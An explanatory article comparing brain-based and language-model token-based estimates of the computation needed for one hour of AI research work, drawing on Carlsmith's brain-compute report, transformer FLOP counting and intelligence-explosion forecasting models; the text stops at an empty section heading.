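# The computing cost of a researcher-hour: brain-based and token-based estimates compared

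## What are the two ways of costing an hour of research in computation?

The computing cost of a researcher-hour is the amount of arithmetic a machine would have to perform to do what a competent human researcher does in one hour. AI forecasters want this figure so they can estimate how many artificial researchers a company could run on its chips. They calculate it in two ways. One method multiplies an estimate of the human brain's computing power by the length of an hour. The other multiplies the computation a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) performs for each small piece of text by the amount of text an hour of work requires. The brain-based estimate is often ten to a thousand times larger, though some choices of inputs make it the smaller of the two.

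### The units

Both methods measure computation in floating point operations (FLOP). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, defines a FLOP as one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating point numbers, which are numbers written in a computer's version of scientific notation.

FLOP is a count of floating-point operations, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers use "FLOPS" for both. Carlsmith gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for the V100, a chip that cost roughly $10,000 in 2020. At that rate, the chip performs 3.6×10^17 FLOP in an hour.

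A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. To produce a token, the model combines the text so far with its parameters through many multiplications and additions. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the number of these active parameters determines how much computation the token takes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters.

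The researcher-hour is a looser unit than any of these. It is the work a competent researcher does in an hour, including reading, thinking, writing code and deciding what to try next. It measures work rather than elapsed time, so a system that does the same work in ten minutes has still supplied one researcher-hour. It also assumes that the system can do the work. Carlsmith attaches that condition to his brain estimate ("given the right software, which may be very hard to create"), and Epoch AI likewise restricts its count of "digital workers" to tasks that AI systems can already perform. The value of an hour of research also varies with the researcher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not substitute for one genius. An estimate of the computing cost per researcher-hour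 therefore applies only to work of a stated quality.

### The two formulas

The brain-based method gives what we can call a brain-hour:

brain-hour = B × 3,600

Here B, the brain anchor, is the number of FLOP/s sufficient to match what a human brain does, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The usual central value for B is 10^15, from Carlsmith's review of the neuroscience. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. He did not claim that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or that a machine needs that many, since the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's way.

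The token-based method multiplies a cost per token by a number of tokens:

token-based estimate = 2 × N × T

N is the number of active parameters, and T is the number of tokens that correspond to one researcher-hour. The factor of 2 is there because a model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Some forecasters start from a speed of r tokens per second, so T is r × 3,600.

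An example with round numbers shows how far apart the results can fall. With B at 10^15, a brain-hour is

10^15 × 3,600 = 3.6×10^18 FLOP.

For the token-based estimate, take a model with 10^11 active parameters (a hundred billion, inside Epoch AI's range for GPT-5) and suppose that an hour of research corresponds to 10 tokens per second, or about 450 words a minute. Each token costs 2×10^11 FLOP. The hour contains 36,000 tokens. The total is

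2×10^11 × 36,000 = 7.2×10^15 FLOP.

The gap, G, is the brain-hour divided by the token-based estimate:

3.6×10^18 ÷ 7.2×10^15 = 500.

When the token count comes from a speed, the 3,600 seconds in an hour cancel, which leaves G = B ÷ (2 × N × r). The comparison is then between 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and 2×10^12 FLOP/s for the model at its steady 10 tokens per second.

The two estimates would be equal, with G at 1, if the model in the example processed 18 million tokens in the hour, about 13.5 million words. They would also be equal if it kept to 10 tokens per second but had 50 trillion active parameters, more than 150 times Epoch AI's upper figure for GPT-5. A larger change in either would make the token-based estimate higher. A tenfold change in any one input changes the gap tenfold.

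### What the number is for

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the use of the number in a formula. They imagine an AI system that substitutes perfectly for a human AI researcher and costs an amount c of computing power to run. A company has an amount K of computing power for running models, and A stands for the quality of its algorithms, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. The number of copies the company can run is A × K ÷ c. With H human researchers on the staff, total research labour becomes

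H + (A × K ÷ c).

This labour improves the algorithms, which raises A and allows more copies to run. If this feedback loop is strong enough, it produces what the literature calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI research itself sharply accelerates AI progress. The two costing methods give competing estimates of c.

Real hardware gives an idea of the stakes. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of around 480,000 H100 chips (an Nvidia processor for data centres) for running models, and that these could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day. That figure already allows for low utilisation: Epoch AI assumed that a running model uses only 5% to 30% of a chip's peak FLOP/s. Spread over 24 hours, 10^25 FLOP a day is about 4.2×10^23 FLOP an hour. Divide by the brain-hour and OpenAI could have run about 116,000 researchers around the clock. Divide by the token-based estimate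 from the example and the answer is about 58 million. (If we count researchers who work eight hours a day, both numbers triple and the ratio stays at 500.)

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI laboratories together employ roughly 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. If artificial researchers could do the job, they would outnumber those employees under either method. There would be about 12 for every current employee under one method and 5,800 under the other.

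Both methods are in use. The economic model *GATE* (2025) starts from the brain. It takes Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, about 3×10^22 FLOP a year, as the anchor for the tasks that are hardest to automate, then raises it to 10^24 FLOP a year on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. That central value is about 1.1×10^20 FLOP an hour, some 16,000 times the token-based estimate in the example. Chan and colleagues use tokens instead, dividing the tokens a developer can generate in a day by the tokens that correspond to a researcher's day, and arrive at a workforce of "at least millions". Doing the calculation in FLOP would give the same result, because the compute per token, 2 × N, would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel.

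Some questions can be answered without settling which estimate is right. If the computation per researcher-hour stays fixed while the hardware doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, whatever that amount of computation is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on this to project growth in AI research effort, assuming that extra computing power goes to running more copies rather than giving each copy more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly uses the computing power available for running models to represent the number of AI researchers, with a separate term for how capable they are. Even the conditions for an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's model do not contain this quantity, c. It matters for questions about absolute levels, such as how many AI researchers a company could run this year, or how soon their combined effort would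 exceed that of the human staff.

A 500-fold difference in headcount also doesn't necessarily mean a 500-fold difference in the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu include a penalty for working in parallel, an exponent on research effort that is at most 1. If that exponent were 0.5, for example, and AI labour made up nearly all the research input, 500 times the labour would yield only about 22 times the progress. If research also depends heavily on experiments that need their own computing power, extra researchers may add very little. Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how far labour can replace such experiments, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers.

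### Running, training and speed

These estimates cover the computation needed to run a system, which is called inference. Training the system takes separate computation, usually far more. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. Training happens before the first copy runs and doesn't have to be repeated for additional copies. The computation needed for training therefore determines whether AI researchers can exist at all, but it isn't part of the computation needed for an additional hour of their work.

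The computation used for experiments should also be counted separately. An AI researcher, human or artificial, spends part of the day launching test runs on a company's chips, and these can use a great deal of computation. The brain-hour and the token-based estimate both cover only the researcher's own thinking, reading and writing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses "compute" in its model to mean inference computation for automated researchers, and the model does not cover shortages of computation for training or experiments. Whitfill and Wu likewise use separate variables for running, training and research.

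The distinction also affects how much hardware to count. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's chips were running models, while the rest were used for training and experiments. Dividing the computing power of all the chips by the computation needed for a researcher-hour would give more than twice as many researchers as counting only the chips that run models, and would leave no chips for their experiments.

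Besides FLOP, a running system needs memory and the bandwidth to move data in and out of it. Carlsmith assumes for his estimate that both are plentiful enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but in practice they often are not. A report of October 2026 listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates how many AI agents could run at once by starting from the supply of memory.

The speed at which a copy works doesn't change the computation needed for a researcher-hour. The model in the example takes an hour to finish its 36,000 tokens because it runs at 10 tokens per second, but it need not run at that speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumes that users expect at least 35 output tokens per second. At that rate, the same model would finish the 36,000 tokens in about 17 minutes. It would still use 7.2×10^15 FLOP, because the same number of tokens would pass through the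 same parameters. Each copy would use 3.5 times as many FLOP/s for a shorter time, so a fixed stock of chips would support fewer copies, each working faster, for the same total of researcher-hours per day.

The brain anchor can be confusing here because its unit, FLOP/s, makes it look like a speed. By the brain-based estimate, a machine with suitable software running at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times the central value of B, would supply ten researcher-hours every hour. Each researcher-hour would still require 3.6×10^18 FLOP.

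Forecasts that report a number of copies therefore need to give their speed as well. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of AI development, predicts that at the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. Counted by speed alone, that is 50 million researcher-hours every hour. However, a million of these copies would not be equivalent to 50 million running at human speed. Chan and colleagues note that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and the faster copies would finish those sooner.

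## Where does the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain come from?

The brain anchor's central value, 10^15 FLOP/s, comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisation wanted to forecast when AI systems would be able to do various human tasks. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. One of his examples is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour.

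He puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between brain cells.

### Counting spikes

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down the neuron's output fibre to its junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it triggers the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. If that voltage crosses a threshold, the receiving neuron fires its own spike. The size of a synapse's effect on the voltage is called its weight, which varies between synapses and changes with experience.

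The mechanistic method estimates how much computation it would take to model these signals. A process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends, Carlsmith reasons, so a model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest of the biology. The calculation starts with

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike.

Most estimates give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain.

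The average firing rate of neurons is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and several older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average near that. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, mainly because of the energy spikes use. He cites a calculation by Peter Lennie (2003) that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie estimated an average of 0.16 for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings may overstate the average rate. The experts Carlsmith spoke to tended to use 1 to 10. *Brain performance in TEPS*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting questions, gives a range of 0.1 to 2. If the true average were 10, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

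That leaves the arithmetic per spike. The low figure is 1 FLOP, because the simplest model of a spike's arrival adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is a single addition. The high figure is 100 FLOP. Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith added a margin for whatever else he might be missing, such as the possibility that the brain makes clever use of the randomness in its synapses. The two ends of the range are then

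10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s

10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

The range spans a factor of 10,000. The synapse count contributes a factor of 10, the firing rate another 10 and the FLOP per spike 100. Better measurements of synapses and firing rates would still leave a hundredfold uncertainty in the FLOP per spike. The figure of 10^15 is in the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. For example, 10^14 synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per spike give 10^15 FLOP/s.

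### Firing and learning

A model of the brain also has to compute when each neuron fires. This addition is not negligible, even though there are thousands of synapses for every neuron. The calculation above counts a synapse only when a spike arrives, typically once a second or less, while a model of firing usually updates every neuron at short, regular intervals. At a thousand updates a second, the more frequent updates roughly make up for the smaller number of neurons.

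The cost depends on the model. The cheapest option is a ReLU, the function in many artificial neural networks that passes positive inputs on and turns negative ones into zero. Eugene Izhikevich (2004) published costs for two more realistic options: his own simplified model and the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the electrical currents in a neuron. A far more expensive one is the artificial network that David Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained to imitate a single neuron. Carlsmith scales all four up to 10^11 neurons:

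| Model of one neuron | FLOP per update | Time between updates | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, treating the neuron as one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | about 10^7 | 1 ms | about 10^21 |

He allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing, though he thinks the top figure, from the Hodgkin-Huxley model, is higher than necessary. He describes Izhikevich's model, at about 10^15, as a decent default. Simplified models have done fairly well in some experiments, predicting 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common type of cell in the cortex, according to a 2012 review he cites. However, the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing in the branches where a neuron receives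 most of its inputs.

For learning, Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives the same ceiling of 10^17 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar allowed at least 10 FLOP per spike. Some of the changes involved in learning are slow enough to require little compute. In one study, adult mice lost and grew only 3% to 5% of their dendritic spines, the small protrusions where many synapses sit, over two weeks. The standard way of training artificial networks adds a backward pass that takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so by analogy learning would roughly double the total. These estimates are not very secure, because neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, and Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, suggested that the brain may also tune its ion channels (the pores that let charged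 particles into a cell), which greatly outnumber synapses.

Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's other signalling systems. Glia, the brain cells that aren't neurons, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, spread slowly, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. His case is weaker for electrical synapses, where current flows directly from one cell to another. One expert suggested modelling these with an update at every time step. With millisecond steps, they would then dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because of his impression that specialists consider them minor.

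The estimates for synapses, firing and learning each range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, so strictly they add up to between 3×10^13 and 3×10^17. Carlsmith rounds the total back to 10^13 to 10^17 because he considers the limits "sufficiently made-up and arbitrary". He started from 1 FLOP per spike, added a margin of ten to a hundred times and checked that the other components would fit, so the matching ranges are not three independent confirmations.

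### How much computation can one neuron do?

Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals, pose the most serious challenge to the range. They can produce their own spikes, and in one set of measurements in live animals they did so five to ten times as often as the cell body. If each branch processes its inputs before passing them on, a single neuron might behave like a small network.

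Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A simple model adds them up (1,000 FLOP) and applies one nonlinear function (10 FLOP), for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear function. The branches use 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOP, and combining their results in the cell body takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can do more interesting things with 11% more computation. Since a tree can't have more branches than inputs, the computation can't increase more than about elevenfold.

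But this comparison assumes a model that processes all 1,000 inputs at every step, whereas the main calculation counts operations only when a spike arrives. With 1,000 inputs each firing once a second, that is about one addition per millisecond. Also applying a hundred nonlinear functions every millisecond could multiply the required computation a hundredfold or more. The argument is a good reason to doubt extreme estimates, but it doesn't show that the computation in dendrites fits comfortably within the FLOP/s estimated for synapses.

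Beniaguev and colleagues tested the question more directly. They took a detailed biological simulation of a cortical neuron, fed it random inputs and trained artificial networks to predict its output millisecond by millisecond. An accurate prediction took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. When they removed the effect of one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith puts the cost of the larger network at about 2×10^10 FLOP/s. For the whole brain that becomes

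2×10^10 × 10^11 = 2×10^21 FLOP/s,

which is two million times the central value.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for discounting this figure. Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their network as an upper bound and thought a smaller one might do. They were also predicting the neuron's exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, which may be more detail than the brain's work depends on. And this was a single study, unpublished when Carlsmith wrote. More generally, the difficulty of predicting a system is a poor measure of what the system can do. A hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that might be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed teaching a real neuron to perform a task that needs a network of that size, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher numbers. Without it, the result shows that a neuron's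 behaviour can be complicated, but not how much of the complication is useful.

### Why the count could be wrong

The estimate depends largely on counting operations per spike rather than per time step. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and a thousand steps a second, this takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per update, and the lower figure is already the top of Carlsmith's range. He regards the idle updates as an engineering inefficiency, since in the simple model nothing changes at a synapse between spikes. That seems reasonable for a synapse with a fixed weight, but less clearly so for one whose internal chemistry keeps changing, as in some models of learning.

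The count could also be much too high. Large groups of neurons often seem to represent the same information, perhaps because a single neuron is unreliable. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith says he would have investigated this possibility first if he had had more time.

He also tries the method on the V100, a chip whose capacity he already knows. It has about 2×10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per tick and conclude that matching it takes 2×10^19 FLOP/s. Its real capacity is about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting the parts of a brain could produce an overestimate in the same way, although we can't tell from the analogy how large it would be. The method could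 also produce an underestimate, if a model at the level of spikes and synapses turned out not to reproduce what the brain does at all.

Nobody had ruled that out in 2020. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but no one had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Lack of computing power does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Carlsmith noticed that the experts' answers depended a good deal on their starting point. Some began with simple models and asked for proof that more detail was necessary, while others began with the full complexity of the biology and asked for proof that any of it could be left out. On balance, he finds the reasons for expecting a lower requirement more convincing than those for a higher one.

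### Scaling up from the eye

The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already approximate. It takes the computing power the computer needs for that job and scales it up to the whole brain, without counting synapses.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 with the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that carries out the first stage of vision. About a million ganglion cells carry its output to the brain. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, which in his experience with robot vision took about 100 calculations per detection. Ten detections a second for each cell gives

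10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is up to about 100,000 times as heavy as the retina, which brings the total to 10^14. Carlsmith points out that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for, including anticipating motion and adjusting to changes in light. Artificial networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells take far more computation. The two he examined would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina.

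The choice of scaling factor matters about as much as the retina estimate. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Across all the scaling factors Carlsmith considers, Moravec's figure gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, and the artificial networks give 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treats the higher range as only weak evidence that his own is too low. He argues that the networks' size partly reflects their designers' choices, and he is unsure how they would scale to a million cells.

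His other test case is the visual cortex, where he compares the brain with a program that classifies photographs. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary of the research, sets out the calculation. The program, EfficientNet-B2, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so it would need 10^10 FLOP/s to keep up. To get from there to a brain, he has to guess how much more computation the program would need to be as good as a person, and what share of the brain's capacity people use for the same task. His middle guesses are a hundred times more computation and 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. That makes

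10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.001 = 10^15 FLOP/s

with the larger share, and 10^16 with the smaller one. Less and more demanding guesses take the answer down to 10^13 and up to 3×10^17.

This is close to the mechanistic range, but the agreement is weak evidence. Carlsmith calls his guesses "very made-up", and each could easily be off by a factor of ten. The visual cortex also does much more than name objects. For example, it takes part in prediction and in controlling movement. He concludes only that the mechanistic range is probably not far too low.

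### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method starts from the brain's power consumption of about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information. At body temperature it is about 3×10^-21 joules, so 20 watts can pay for at most

20 ÷ (3×10^-21) ≈ 7×10^21 erasures per second.

If every FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer running on the brain's power could perform 7×10^21 FLOP/s. With 8-bit numbers, the limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s. Accounting for how real chips multiply numbers lowers the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

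This is not a firm ceiling, because the brain need not work like a chip. In theory, a system can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, and a conventional computer might then need more FLOP/s than the limit to copy it. Carlsmith still thinks that matching the brain is unlikely to require more FLOP/s than the limit. Several of the experts he asked were confident that the brain can erase far more bits per second than the number of FLOP/s needed to match it, partly because they expect biological hardware to waste a lot of energy.

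The communication method is based on how much information the brain moves. Carlsmith describes it only briefly and did not check the estimates. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, roughly compared the brain with a V100 chip and judged that the brain moves information about as well as the chip or worse. If the brain's computing power is also similar to the chip's or lower, 10^14 FLOP/s or less would be enough to match the brain.

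AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark that times a computer as it searches through a large network of linked points. Treating each spike at a synapse as one step along a link gives

(1.8 to 3.2)×10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS.

To convert the brain's estimated TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight leading supercomputers, which had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Carlsmith reports that multiplying by this ratio gives about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s for the brain.

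Spikes are easier to count than computations, which is the advantage of this approach, but its weak point is the conversion from communication to FLOP/s. In remarks that AI Impacts quotes, an engineer involved with the benchmark complained of a "tremendous imbalance" between how fast modern computers calculate and how fast they move data. If supercomputers can do more arithmetic than their communication can supply with data, their ratio of FLOP/s to communication will overstate the FLOP/s needed for a brain's level of communication.

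### Carlsmith's conclusion and other estimates

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain's task performance, given suitable software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10%. He adds that there is no consensus on the question in neuroscience or anywhere else. His median estimate for the kind of brain model that best fits the mechanistic evidence is also around 10^15 FLOP/s.

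The claim that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough is consistent with a 40% chance that it falls short, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith also warns that his choice of experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower requirements. Using 10^15 as a central value is fair, but giving a single number makes the estimate look much more certain than it is.

Others have reached very different figures, often because they were answering a different question. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain (copy its workings in software) at many levels of detail. Eric Drexler (2019) compared the brain with deep learning systems for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text. Ray Kurzweil (2005) gave an upper bound for simulating a person closely enough to preserve their personality. The table compares these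 with the estimates above, using the figures Carlsmith reports.

| Estimate | FLOP/s or similar operations | Why it differs from Carlsmith's range |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | Scales up from the retina and counts only the detection of edges and motion |
| Christiano | 10^14 or less | Compares the brain's communication with that of one chip |
| Drexler | 10^15 is enough | Starts from the cost of AI systems that do comparable tasks, with no model of neurons |
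| AI Impacts | about 10^16 to 3×10^17 | Counts spikes, then multiplies by the ratio of arithmetic to communication in supercomputers |
| Sarpeshkar | at least 6×10^16 | Assumes 5 spikes per second and at least 50 FLOP for each one |
| Kurzweil | 10^19 at most | Allows 1,000 calculations per spike for processing in dendrites |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up | 2×10^21 | Replaces every neuron with a seven-layer network |
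| Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 to 10^43 | Runs from groups of neurons down to the random behaviour of single molecules |

Sandberg and Bostrom's range is wide mostly because they consider copies that include different amounts of the biology, rather than because any one quantity is uncertain. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants tended to favour a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons, which Sandberg and Bostrom put at 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model of the cell's chemistry, at 10^25. Copying a particular brain may require that much detail, but building a machine to do the same work may require far less, so these figures shouldn't simply be averaged with Moravec's or Drexler's.

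The agreement among the lower estimates also provides less support than it might appear to. Max Tegmark (2017) also gets 10^15, by multiplying 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one spike per second. Carlsmith found many earlier estimates of this type, from about 10^12 to 10^17, which differed mainly in the number of synapses and the firing rate they assumed. If counting spikes is the wrong approach, all of these estimates are wrong for the same reason. Drexler's estimate is more useful as a check because it doesn't depend on synapses or spikes, although it does depend on judging how much of the brain's work a given AI system covers.

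### The range in brain-hours

At the central value, a brain-hour is 3.6×10^18 FLOP. The two ends of the mechanistic range give

10^13 × 3,600 = 3.6×10^16 FLOP

10^17 × 3,600 = 3.6×10^20 FLOP.

Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the chips that OpenAI was using to run models, those chips could have supported 116,000 researchers at the central value, 11.6 million at the low end and about 1,200 at the high end. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed 10^21 FLOP/s. At that level, a brain-hour would take 3.6×10^24 FLOP, and the same chips could not have supported even one researcher.

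## How much computation does a language model spend on one token?

A language model uses about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. Engineers can count these operations because they wrote the program, whereas neuroscientists have to guess at the brain's. Anyone can check the count for an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the parameters. For a closed model such as GPT-5, outsiders first have to estimate the number of parameters.

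### Two operations per weight

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that represent each token as a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses 16,384 numbers per token and has 126 layers.

Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication. To compute one output number, the model multiplies each input number by a separate weight and adds the product to a running total. A layer with three inputs and two outputs has 3 × 2 = 6 weights, so it performs 6 multiplications and 6 additions, or 12 FLOP. The ratio is still 2 FLOP per weight when there are billions of weights.

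The rule became standard after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that a model uses about 2N FLOP to process one token, plus a term that depends on the length of the text. They left out some minor operations, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, which happen once per number, while each number is used in thousands of multiplications. They also left the embedding table out of N, because the model only looks up a token's starting numbers there instead of multiplying by the whole table. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses two FLOP per parameter.

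Training takes more computation per token. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. That makes 6N per training token, compared with 2N for running the model.

### Models that use only some of their weights

A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Small 4, for example, has 128 experts and uses 4 per token. The other 124 do no arithmetic for that token, but they have to stay in memory because the next token may need some of them.

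Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its larger model, Mistral Large 4, with 52 billion active. The cost per token is therefore

2 × 52×10^9 = 1.04×10^11 FLOP.

Using the total parameter count would give 2.1×10^12 FLOP, about 20 times too much. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters when Mistral opened a preview in early October. The difference between the two active-parameter figures changes the computation per token by only 6%.

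The table compares Mistral Large 4 with Llama 3 405B and Kimi K2.6. Llama 3 405B uses all its weights for every token. Epoch AI used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1×10^11 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 52 billion | 1.0×10^11 |
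| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4×10^10 |

The two newer models are more than twice as large as Llama 3 405B but use about an eighth to a thirteenth as much arithmetic per token.

### The cost of a long text

In every layer, the model also uses information from earlier tokens, through a step called attention. It keeps two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. It compares the new token with each key to measure how relevant that earlier token is, then adds up the values in proportion to their relevance. This step multiplies numbers derived from the text by one another rather than by the model's weights, so the 2N rule doesn't count it.

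Comparing a new token with one key takes a multiplication and an addition for each number in the key, and adding up the values takes the same again. In a standard transformer this comes to

attention FLOP for one token = 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens,

where the width is the length of the list of numbers for each token. For Llama 3 405B, each earlier token adds 4 × 126 × 16,384, or about 8.3×10^6 FLOP. The weights cost 8.1×10^11 FLOP, so the two are equal when

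earlier tokens = 8.1×10^11 ÷ (8.3×10^6) ≈ 98,000.

With 1,000 earlier tokens, attention adds only 1% to the computation for the weights. It adds about 25% at 25,000 tokens, which Epoch AI takes as typical of coding agents' requests. Attention and the weights need equal computation at roughly 100,000 tokens, which is about 74,000 words, the length of a novel. At a million tokens, attention needs ten times as much computation as the weights.

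Kaplan and colleagues give a rule of thumb that attention is a small part of the computation when the text is much shorter than 12 times the model's width. For Llama 3 405B, that threshold is about 197,000 tokens. This is twice the figure above because their formula averages over a whole text, and attention takes less computation for early tokens, which have fewer tokens before them. They could safely ignore attention because their models handled only 1,024 tokens at a time, but Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million.

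*Context Parallelism for Scalable Million-Token Inference* (2024) reports that Llama 3 405B uses 8.1×10^17 FLOP on its weights and 4.1×10^18 FLOP on attention to read a million tokens. The total of 4.9×10^18 FLOP is more than a brain-hour at the central value. A system of 128 H100 chips completed the computation in 77 seconds.

The context length at which attention requires more arithmetic than the weights depends on the model's design. Mixture-of-experts models reduce the arithmetic for the weights but not for attention, so this length is shorter if the number of layers and the width stay the same. Kimi K2.6 stores its keys and values in compressed form, which, according to Epoch AI, roughly triples the arithmetic for attention when the model writes but moves much less data. Published formulas for attention can also differ by a factor of two. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) attributes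 this to whether the formulas include comparisons with later tokens, which a language model does not use and efficient software skips.

Chips also generate fewer tokens per second when the texts are long. Epoch AI estimates that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips in existence at the end of 2025 could have generated 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, if every request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 128,000 tokens of input, the figure falls to 500 million. The longer requests contain about 14 times as many tokens, but output falls 40-fold, so the average token takes nearly three times as much chip time.

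### Reading, writing and reusing text

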